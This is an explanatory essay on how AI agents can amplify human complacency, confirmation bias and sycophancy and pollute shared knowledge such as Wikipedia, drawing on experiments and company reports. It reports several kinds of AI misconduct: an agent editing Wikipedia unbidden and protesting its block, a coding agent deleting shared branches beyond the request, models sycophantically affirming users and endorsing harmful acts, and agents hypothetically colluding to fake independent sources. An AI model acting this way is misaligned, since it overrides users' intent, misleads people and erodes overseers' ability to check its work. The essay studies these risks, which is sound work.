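# How AI agents can amplify human bias and degrade shared knowledge

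## What does the claim say, and what must be known first?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or an editing account, with little human input between steps. Agents now search the web, summarise what they find, write articles and edit public pages. Some researchers worry that users may stop checking an agent that is usually right, and may welcome its help in defending what they already believe. Others worry that agents may add errors to shared knowledge resources faster than volunteers and referees can remove them. These resources are bodies of information that many people use and maintain, such as Wikipedia, a search index, the scientific literature or a public question-and-answer site.

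The claim is that the two worries reinforce each other. People who check less let more errors into shared resources, and those errors make later checking harder because the next person checks against the same resources. Either worry could be sound without the other, so the link between them needs its own evidence. For example, a radiologist who trusts faulty software too much may harm patients without affecting shared knowledge, and a spammer can fill a forum with false posts that nobody believes.

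### One sentence in an encyclopaedia

In a fictional case, someone asks an agent to improve articles on local history in an online encyclopaedia. The agent adds "The stone bridge collapsed in the flood of 1911" to the article on a small town and cites a county history. The book exists, and the cited page mentions both the bridge and the flood. But the historian reports only that the council closed the bridge for repairs that year.

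A volunteer reviewing recent changes sees a tidy sentence with a full reference, from an account with forty sound edits, and accepts it without checking the book. Some weeks later, a reader asks a search engine what happened to the bridge. The search engine returns an AI search answer, a reply it composes from retrieved pages, which states that the bridge collapsed. The reader opens the encyclopaedia to make sure, finds the same claim, and counts two independent sources. But the search answer came from the encyclopaedia, and the encyclopaedia's sentence came from one misreading.

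Suppose the reader then writes an anniversary piece for the town's newspaper, and another agent adds that piece to the encyclopaedia as another reference. At first, anyone could have found the error by checking one book. Now someone who doubts the claim has to work out that the newspaper, the search answer and the encyclopaedia all go back to the same edit, and will probably give up sooner. Nobody in the chain lied, and it was fairly reasonable for the volunteer to trust the account because of its record.

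Agents that edit an encyclopaedia on their own already exist. In the first week of March 2026, an agent with the username TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that its operator, a technology executive named Bryan Jacobs, had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting. Wikipedia blocked the account, and the agent published blog posts in protest. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes one post, which names articles the agent had chosen and written and states that the edits cited verifiable sources. The fictional agent could truthfully post the same defence, since a reader can verify that a source exists and still find that it does not support the sentence citing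 it.

### Where judgement gives way

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, takes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching vigilantly for information. This leads to commission errors, in which someone follows a machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. If the encyclopaedia runs a filter for suspicious edits, the volunteer would make an omission error by treating the lack of a flag as proof that the bridge sentence is sound.

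By the criteria that *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* draws from earlier definitions, automation complacency occurs when a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than some proper rate and performs worse as a result. The proper rate depends on how often the system is wrong. If one in ten thousand of the account's edits is wrong, leaving the forty-first reference unopened may be reasonable, but if one in twenty is wrong, it is complacency.

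So complacency concerns how closely a person watches the machine, and automation bias concerns how much weight they give its output when deciding. A volunteer who never opens the county history is complacent. One who reads there about the repairs but keeps the agent's claim of a collapse because the agent is usually right shows automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both, and reports them in experts as well as beginners.

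Older definitions did not have to account for a volunteer who may not know that a machine wrote the sentence. A person who doesn't suspect automation can hardly be deferring to it. In that case, the account's record and the polished prose persuade the volunteer. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, cites research in which fluent text encourages over-reliance and reduces the analytic effort people use to catch errors. This is a problem for any remedy that depends on people being wary of machines.

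Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking, interpreting and remembering evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. It predates AI and occurs without it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the medical version, in which a clinician gives too much weight to findings that fit the presumed diagnosis and ignores those that refute it. Similarly, a reader who grew up with the story that the flood washed the bridge away will stop searching at the first page that supports it.

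Sycophancy, by contrast, is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Asked "The flood destroyed the bridge, didn't it?", a sycophantic system says yes even if it didn't. If the user is also looking for agreement, neither the user nor the system corrects the mistake, though a blunt librarian might have.

### What an agent adds to a chatbot or a search engine

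A conventional search engine returns a list of links, and the person decides which to open. A chatbot writes an answer, but only when someone asks a question, and the answer stays in the conversation unless someone copies it out. An agent can do several of these steps without waiting for a person.

An AI agent can keep working without a new request for each action. Ilyas Lebleu, the Wikipedia editor who proposed the site's stricter guideline on AI-written text, told Reporters' Lab in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that "an AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day." Volunteers, by contrast, review edits in their spare time.

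An agent can also keep a record of the user. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, expect agents to remember a person's preferences and past interactions over long periods and to anticipate needs the person has not yet voiced. Unlike a chatbot without memory, which can flatter a user one question at a time, such an agent could carry the user's leanings from one task into the next, including tasks where the user never expressed a view.

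An agent also chooses which sources to use. Its user usually sees the finished report and may never see the pages the agent passed over, whereas someone who scrolls past a headline at least knows that another view exists. Marchal and colleagues point out that the way current models weigh conflicting sources remains largely opaque, and that an agent built for efficiency may cut out the detours that lead people to things they were not looking for.

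Finally, an agent with an editing account can write to the same resources it reads, so biased output and degraded shared knowledge can reinforce each other. A search engine that ranks a false page highly spreads the falsehood without changing the page, but an agent can create the page and later retrieve it as evidence.

### Operators and commons

The worry about checking goes back to industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical and power plants, with examples from aircraft. Her argument starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to automate the job away. The operator must still watch the automatic system for faults and take over when it fails, because nobody could work out how to automate those tasks.

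Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed both to monitor an automated system and to take over from it. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over requires skill, which decays without use, so a once experienced operator who has only been monitoring may perform like a novice when the plant malfunctions. She also noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She concluded that the most successful systems, those that rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

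Bainbridge's points about attention and disuse apply well to a volunteer at an encyclopaedia, but another of her arguments fits less neatly. She held that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and on more dimensions, nobody can check in real time that it follows its rules correctly, so the person monitoring it has an impossible task. A volunteer can compare one sentence with one page of a county history, but this takes a trip to the library, and the encyclopaedia receives a great many sentences. The obstacle is the time and effort that checking takes, which designers can at least change.

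The worry about shared resources comes from a more recent paper. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) describes how models that generate text, images and code depend on a stock of public material and may erode it. The paper's digital commons includes both information, such as wikis, openly licensed images and public code, and the infrastructure beneath it, from internet cables to standards bodies. Huang and Siddarth borrow the economic concept of a common-pool resource, which is hard to stop people from using and which each user depletes. That describes a fishery better than an encyclopaedia, since reading an article doesn't use it up, and Huang and Siddarth themselves refer elsewhere to non-rivalrous digital goods. But the labour of the people who write and repair the articles can run short.

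Huang and Siddarth's argument holds up without the fishery comparison, because the damage they describe comes through pollution and neglect. Models return text to the commons much faster than people can, and the errors in that text are often subtle. People who get their answers from a model may never visit the site the answers came from, and so never contribute to it. Pollution had already occurred on a small scale when bots wrote most of the articles in the Cebuano and Swedish Wikipedias. Researchers who assumed that Wikipedia was good human writing trained models on those articles, which made the models' output worse. Huang and Siddarth also allowed for the opposite outcome, in which more people create things with a model's help, and they said that researchers had studied very few of these risks and none of them extensively.

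Later writers trace the phrase "epistemic commons" to this paper, but it appears there only in a quotation from the Consilience Project. In that quotation, it means the trusted norms, processes and institutions through which a democracy comes to accept certain facts as true. Marchal and colleagues use it to mean the primary sources of ground truth that people and agents both rely on. The bridge example involves both senses, because a review process failed and let a false sentence damage a source.

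Later work says more about how one kind of failure contributes to the other. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) uses the term "epistemic pollution" for material that looks like a legitimate scientific contribution but is unreliable, whether through fraud or carelessness. It attributes the problem to the fact that producing a plausible paper has become easy while verifying one has not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further and claims that verification becomes "exponentially harder" as models improve, but it gives no measurements to support this general claim.

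Checking may also decline because people copy each other. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who learn from their peers, and seeing others use AI output without verifying it can weaken their own habit of verifying. Interfaces that kept verification easy and visible prevented the collapse in the settings tested. When the modellers simulated individual users instead of averages, checking declined gradually, without a tipping point, which they think would make the decline harder to notice in real use. However, the model represents only part of the loop because it holds the quality of the AI constant. People check less and less, but their failure to check never degrades the material from which the AI draws its answers.

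### Epistemic agents, their risks and their uses

Marchal and colleagues combine the two lines of thought by defining an epistemic AI agent as an entity that can pursue epistemic goals without sustained human input and that shapes the external epistemic environment. "Epistemic" here means having to do with knowledge, so the goals include gathering information and avoiding error. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can hold justified beliefs, but the definition doesn't depend on the answer because it concerns only what a system does to the world outside it.

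An agent that books flights pursues no epistemic goal in this sense, so it doesn't meet the second condition. The search engine in the bridge example shapes what people believe, but it fits the first condition poorly because it answers only when someone asks. The editing agent meets both conditions.

The paper then sorts the likely effects by whether they arise between an agent and its user or across society as a whole:

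| | Opportunities | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual** | Teaching fitted to the learner; help with attention and with noticing one's own biases; protection against deception, and support when dealing with experts | Weaker reasoning through disuse; misinformation, with physical harm where an agent guides action; a narrowed range of views, made worse by flattery |
| **Society** | Support for groups that reason together; new knowledge from the study of large systems; fact-checking at scale and more inclusive archives | Distorted evidence and false consensus; dependence on agents to process information at all; growing sameness in how people frame questions and weigh evidence |

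Many of the entries come in pairs that depend on the same ability. An agent can use detailed information about a user's beliefs to flatter those beliefs or to point out new evidence against them, and Marchal and colleagues propose the second use. Similarly, an agent that can edit thousands of articles can correct them or make them worse.

The bridge example belongs under distorted evidence. In a similar scenario from the paper, an agent preparing a report on market sentiment reports a fictional story about a company's collapse as news, and other AI systems spread it. The paper also raises the possibility that agents might collude to produce content that seems to come from several independent sources. Collusion is more alarming, but the two sources in the bridge example came from ordinary copying.

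Dependence on agents, listed in the same row of the table, completes the loop. As agents produce more, information may become too plentiful and complex for a person to verify, and people then turn to agents to verify it. Someone who doubts the bridge sentence but cannot trace its history asks an agent whether it is true.

The argument is a forecast. Marchal and colleagues place their work in "anticipatory ethics", which tries to identify problems before a technology becomes entrenched, and they ran no experiment and collected no data. The figures they cite come from others and mostly establish scale. One is an estimate that AI wrote part or all of about 9% of recent US news articles, which doesn't measure whether readers were misled. Marchal and colleagues also concede that a loss of cognitive skill may take years to show, and that how to measure a society's epistemic health is an open problem.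 Their proposals, which range from verifiable credentials for agents to protected reference collections, rest on the same forecast.

A forecast like this should at least specify what would count against it. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) does so for the closely related thesis that AI use drains the common stock of knowledge. It would count against the thesis if public contributions did not fall in fields with heavy AI use, after allowing for people moving to other sites. It would also count against it if people put the effort they saved into better public work, if AI systems added general knowledge as fast as they displaced human contributions to it, or if AI recommendations in those fields did not get worse over a long enough period. The half of the claim about human judgement can be tested more simply, by comparing how many errors people catch with and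 without a machine's help.

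## Why do people stop checking an agent that is usually right?

A programmer who reads every command that a coding agent proposes has less time to write code or answer colleagues. Checking takes about as long however good the agent is, but it catches fewer mistakes as the agent improves. If the error rate falls from one command in twenty to one in a hundred, the programmer reads ninety-nine correct commands for each wrong one, instead of nineteen.

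If the programmer saves effort by reading only the commands that look suspicious, they can miss mistakes, because a language model's mistakes often look like its good work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example involving the company's coding agent, Claude Code, adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Because the command followed sensibly from the request, the user could have seen the problem only by stopping to think about which branches they had meant.

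Missed mistakes also make the agent seem more reliable than it is, because the user counts an unnoticed error as a success until it causes trouble. The table below illustrates this with invented figures for two agents that each take 1,000 actions.

| | Less reliable agent | More reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 5% | 1% |
| Errors made | 50 | 10 |
| Share of errors the user catches | 80% | 10% |
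| Errors caught | 40 | 1 |
| **Errors missed** | **10** | **9** |
| Error rate the user would infer from the errors caught | 4% | 0.1% |

The better agent makes a fifth as many errors, yet nearly as many end up in the finished work. Its user catches only one of the ten errors it makes in 1,000 actions. If they had kept catching 80% of errors, only two would have got through. The user is also more misled about the error rate. Judging by the one error they found, they would estimate it at a tenth of its true value and see good reason to check even less. If the agent's record persuades them to give it three times as much work, 27 errors get through. Experiments are needed to test whether real people's attention drops this steeply.

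Approving the deletion of the shared branches would be an error of commission. Asking the agent to search the code for security holes and then releasing the code without further checks would be an error of omission if the agent had missed one. A permission prompt gives the user a chance to stop the deletion, but no prompt appears for a hole the agent missed.

### Twenty minutes at a flight simulator

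Experimenters studied errors of omission long before language models existed. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants had to catch themselves. For some participants, the routine's detection rate stayed constant, either low or high, and for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

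After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. When people had only the monitoring to do, they noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. So they were able to see the failures, but missed them when they also had an aircraft to fly. Parasuraman and colleagues described these results as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance.

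Steady performance, as well as high reliability, seems to have made people careless in this experiment. The usual summary mentions only reliability, but the constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor. If errors had to be rare before people stopped looking, those participants should have stayed alert, because they had plenty of failures to find. A machine that behaves the same way for twenty minutes, even a mediocre one, gives people little reason to revise their opinion of it.

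*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This condition is hard to avoid with AI agents because people generally delegate a task so they can do something else. Someone who watched an agent and did nothing else might monitor it very well, but would save little time by using it.

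Errors in an agent's report can be harder to spot than the malfunctions in the flight simulator. A participant could see a malfunction by looking at the right part of the screen, but someone may read a false sentence or a bad command in full and notice nothing wrong.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Errors of commission are easier to study with language models, because an experimenter can make the model give wrong answers. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the Wharton School. They used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

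In three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, some participants worked alone while others could choose to consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others. Participants with access consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, compared with working alone, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had misled them. People who feel sure of an answer have less reason to check it again, so these mistakes are harder to correct.

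Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the AI's judgement as their own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a separate task for a good reason, as with a calculator. Participants who trusted AI more surrendered more often, as did those who scored lower on fluid intelligence or enjoyed effortful thinking less. Time pressure changed overall performance in the second experiment, as did payment for correct answers with feedback after each question in the third. Neither removed the harm from a faulty chatbot, although Shaw and Nave think incentives and feedback may have reduced surrender somewhat.

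The same figures also give a reason to rely on the chatbot. If the 25-point gain and the 15-point loss held at any error rate, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. Most people would accept that trade-off from an assistant that is right 95% of the time. But the threshold is low partly because these questions are designed to trip up people working alone, and a specialist answering questions in their own field would have less to gain.

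Shaw and Nave attribute surrender to answers that arrive quickly, read fluently and seem authoritative, which let people skip the effort of reasoning. They suggest that an awkward or surprising answer can prompt more thought. This is plausible, but they varied whether the chatbot was right, not how fluently it wrote, so their experiments show that people follow wrong answers but not how much fluency contributes. The participants also didn't need a long run of correct answers before they trusted the chatbot, since each of them saw both faulty and accurate ones. They may already have trusted it because they had used other chatbots.

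### Permission prompts

Coding agents provide field data because many ask for permission before they act. Claude Code's default mode at the time asked users to approve each command or file change, and Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts. The company calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the share at 97%.

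A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97% of the commands are harmless and wanted, a user who studies each one will also approve 97%. Anthropic compares this figure with how users respond to plans for whole tasks, which they reject 39% of the time. This suggests users do read plans, but it may also mean that plans differ more often from what the user wanted, since a plan involves more choices than a single command.

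To distinguish careful approval from automatic approval, researchers can plant an error and see who notices. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

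Anthropic had a product to promote, and it published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command couldn't harm their own code. A programmer with a real database to lose might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which usually makes people more careful. The decline over a session is harder to interpret because Anthropic's account doesn't mention whether the position of the dangerous prompt was random. If it wasn't, the testers who reached fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, 13.6% is low for commands that Anthropic chose because they were clearly dangerous.

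Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Someone who writes such a rule has deliberately chosen to stop checking, unlike someone who approves the fiftieth prompt without reading it. But a rule written during low-risk work still applies when the agent later works on something more dangerous.

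### Do experienced users check less?

If complacency grows with exposure, long-time users should supervise their agents less than beginners do. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces a February 2026 Anthropic study with evidence on both sides. Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns (stretches of the agent's work), compared with about 5% for beginners. But experienced users also let it do more without approval. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and users grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

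People may be learning a better way to supervise. They let the agent work, watch its progress and stop it when it goes wrong, instead of approving each step. That would be a sensible use of limited attention, and it would be evidence against the simple explanation that people check less because they trust the agent more.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt, while users who have turned prompts off have no other way to stop the agent. Some of the increase may therefore be interruptions that replace refusals. An agent that works without prompts may also do more in each turn, so a user could interrupt more turns while stopping a smaller share of bad actions. The Decoder interprets the same study as showing that experienced users do not intervene much more often.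 Manual approval was also the default setting, according to The Greek Courier, so part of the shift may come from people adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had.

Anthropic also argued that users gave its models less freedom than the models could handle. It cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. But at that rate, a user who hands over a five-hour task has about an even chance of getting a failed result, and so has good reason to check it.

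### More code than reviewers can read

People check agents less partly because they trust them, and partly because agents can produce more work than people have time to read. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague would normally review before it is merged.

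*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

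The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a substantive review, meaning one with a comment written by a person, fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with automated reviews rose from about 19% to about 84%. Changes that did get a substantive human review also waited longer. At first, 90% of them were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

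Several details suggest that reviewers were short of time, although the pattern looks like complacency. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled, as would be expected if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and more work to spread it over. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, AI-authored changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes and were just as likely to get a human review. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. If reviewers had simply come to trust AI-written code, they should have had less to say about it. Some of the decline was also a management decision, because late in the period the company began to send changes through AI review and automatic approval.

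The loss of human review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-authored code. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it also counts against the assumption that less review must mean worse code. The automated reviews may have caught problems that people no longer looked for.

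But people reverse a faulty change only after someone notices the defect. If people at a company read less code and the rate of reversals stays steady, the code may be sound, or nobody may have found the defects yet. After allowing for AI use at the level of April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests, but they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other firms may see a smaller increase in code.

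### Distrust after a visible mistake

People sometimes make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion: they abandon a machine after seeing it err, even when it still does better than the person who takes over. If this were the usual response to AI agents, the worry about complacency would be misplaced, and people would lose more by ignoring good advice.

The same person can show both tendencies, because people can become averse to an agent after they see it make a mistake and complacent when they don't notice its mistakes. In the flight simulator, participants who repeatedly encountered periods of poor performance stayed alert. The user of the more reliable agent in the table above sees only one error in 1,000 actions, so they have little reason to become averse to it. But if that error deletes a week's work, they may refuse to use the agent again, even though its error rate hasn't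 changed.

Data from a product's users also tend to understate aversion, because a programmer who loses faith in Claude Code stops using it and drops out of the statistics on approvals and interruptions. The users who remain, especially those with hundreds of sessions, are the ones whose experience didn't put them off.

### When is it sensible to check less?

A stronger defence of these users is that a reliable machine needs less checking. Suppose that spending a minute reading each action closely catches four out of five errors. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, each check has a 4% chance of preventing an error, so checking is worthwhile if an error would waste more than 25 minutes. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, the threshold rises to just over two hours. A badly named variable would waste far less time than that, but losing a shared branch could easily waste more.

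By this standard, the user of the better agent in the table may have done nothing wrong. They missed nine errors where a careful user would have missed two, but they avoided most of the work of checking 1,000 actions. If the seven extra errors were easy to repair, the saved work was worth it. A low detection rate by itself therefore doesn't show complacency. It may not even show inattention, because the errors that remain as agents improve may be the hardest to recognise.

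Someone who delegates sensibly should catch a larger share of serious errors than of minor ones, while someone who is complacent would not. Anthropic's test is discouraging because most testers let through commands that were clearly dangerous. In the testers' defence, prompts look much the same until a person reads the command. Users can address this by deciding in advance which kinds of action they will always read, such as anything that deletes or publishes. A user who has made no such distinction, and approves a deletion as quickly as a spelling correction, has stopped checking without deciding what is safe to leave unchecked.

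A user who checks less because errors are rare should also resume checking when conditions change, while one who has got used to approving will keep approving. An agent that has handled small repairs well for months may do much worse on a database migration, or after the company behind it replaces the underlying model.

Finally, the person needs a sound basis for believing that the agent is reliable, and a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. In the fictional stone bridge case, the volunteer trusted an account because it had made forty sound edits. An account that gets one edit in twenty wrong would make forty sound edits in a row about 13% of the time, and one that gets one in a hundred wrong would do so about 67% of the time. Ruling out a 1% error rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 edits without an error, and this assumes that somebody opened the sources. If earlier volunteers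 accepted the first forty edits without opening them, as this one did with the forty-first, the record is evidence only that nobody had complained.

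## How can agents strengthen what people already believe?

Checking a claim can make someone surer of a mistake if the check favours what they already believe. In the fictional bridge case, one reader grew up with the story that the 1911 flood washed the bridge away. They ask an agent to "find out how the flood destroyed the stone bridge", which already assumes that it did. The agent searches for pages about the bridge's destruction, finds the encyclopaedia and the newspaper's anniversary piece, and passes over the county history. Because its developer trained it on answers that people rated highly, it adds that the reader remembered correctly. A month later, the agent still has a note of the reader's interest in the disaster, and it includes the collapse in a walking tour it drafts for them.

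The belief gained support from the wording of the question, the choice of pages, the agent's trained tendency to agree, and its memory. Researchers have measured leaning questions in Google searches and the tendency of popular chatbots to agree with users. The effects of an agent's own searches and long-term memory on beliefs are still mostly inferred from those measurements.

### Questions that assume an answer

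People often put their beliefs into their search terms without meaning to. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people for their views on six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and then for the words they would type into Google to learn more. The searches leaned slightly towards each person's existing view (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24). A rater judged that 9% to 34% of the searches, depending on the topic, leaned either way. When another 713 people each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of them said they were looking for confirmation.

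Leung and Urminsky had 1,658 people search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Across six topics, the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed by between 0.29 standard deviations (on crime rates) and 1.39 (on nuclear energy). In a follow-up on caffeine, everyone saw the same balanced results whichever phrase they had received, and the groups' beliefs no longer differed. So the wording affected people's beliefs by determining which pages they saw.

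The everyday effect is smaller than those differences suggest, because most people's own searches lean only slightly toward what they already believe. In a combined test, 751 people either looked up caffeine in their own words or used the phrase "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point of belief before the search predicted 0.64 extra points after it in the first group and 0.55 in the second. Narrow searching explains a modest part of why people keep their opinions, since they mostly kept them after a balanced search too.

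A chatbot's answer reflects the slant of a question in much the same way. When 774 people read ChatGPT 3.5's replies to the opposite phrases, their beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation depending on the phrase, even though the replies acknowledged the other side. Conversation may also make people's questions more one-sided. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) found in *Generative Echo Chamber?* that people asked more biased questions in conversational search than with a conventional search engine. A chatbot that voiced the user's own opinion made the questions more biased still.

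### Pages that fit the question

In the Google experiments, an ordinary search engine returned different pages for opposite phrases, which left people with different beliefs. An agent adds a step because it writes the search terms itself, and it may run dozens of searches for one request. It could break a slanted question into neutral ones and find the county history. It could also repeat the slant in every search and return ten pages that agree, which would look to the user like a thorough investigation.

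More searching doesn't help by itself, at least when people do it. In a small study of 130 people, Leung and Urminsky prompted half of them to search a second time, and that half's final beliefs were tied to their earlier ones at least as closely as after a single search. Asking people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search cut the difference between groups roughly in half.

Changing a chatbot's instructions shifted people's beliefs without any effort on their part. People who used a chatbot instructed to give a balanced view ended up with more positive beliefs about age and mental ability than those who used one instructed to give the most relevant answer. The 793 participants rated the two about equally useful. But these experiments measured whether beliefs changed, and a larger change does not necessarily make a belief more accurate. For example, if the evidence on caffeine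 mostly pointed one way, a balanced set of pages would mislead readers.

### Training that rewards agreement

Companies commonly refine a language model by having people rate its answers, then adjusting it to produce the kind they rate highly. People tend to rate agreement highly, so the process can reward a model for agreeing when it should object. A user may prompt this agreement just by mentioning an opinion, even without asking a leading question.

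Deployed AI systems often agree with their users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the writer, but the models still affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The human rate of affirmation for the Reddit posts is zero by construction, so the comparison exaggerates how much stricter people are in general, and the forum's verdicts are not definitive. Still, models that side with the writer in about half of these cases are poor judges of who was at fault.

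Those models were GPT-4o and its contemporaries, which the companies have since replaced. Older tests of factual questions can also overstate the harm. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a test by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, but the models went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. Giving way to a user who happens to be right also counts as sycophancy, but it does that user no harm.

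Cheng and colleagues then tested how agreement affects people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that wasn't. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with invented conflicts. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference, and neither did a warmer or more mechanical style. Participants also trusted the sycophantic versions more.

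These experiments compare two kinds of advice, so some of the 25% may come from the other chatbot talking people out of their position rather than the sycophantic one hardening it. People who asked nobody might have been just as stubborn as those who asked the sycophantic chatbot.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that short political conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot did the reverse. Their three experiments covered 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased, but thought the disagreeable one was strongly biased. When tested separately, one-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. A company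 could therefore remove the validation from its chatbot and leave most of the effect on beliefs in place.

### What memory might add

Marchal and colleagues expect future agents to have long memories, which could carry a user's leanings into later tasks, but they did not measure this effect.

Personal information about a user has mixed effects on how models respond in benchmarks. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine frontier models on advice, moral judgement and debate. Information about the user made the models align more with that person's feelings, but its effect on whether they kept an independent view depended on the role they were playing. A model given a user's profile may therefore sound more sympathetic without changing its answer.

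Benchmarks also can't show whether months of sycophancy change a person. The longest experiment here lasted three weeks and concerned relationships, not factual beliefs. It was one of five studies, with 3,075 people in total, that Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran for *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They report that sycophantic AI shifts how users approach the people closest to them. That makes a lasting effect on beliefs more plausible, but the studies didn't measure one.

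### Bias that comes back through the machine

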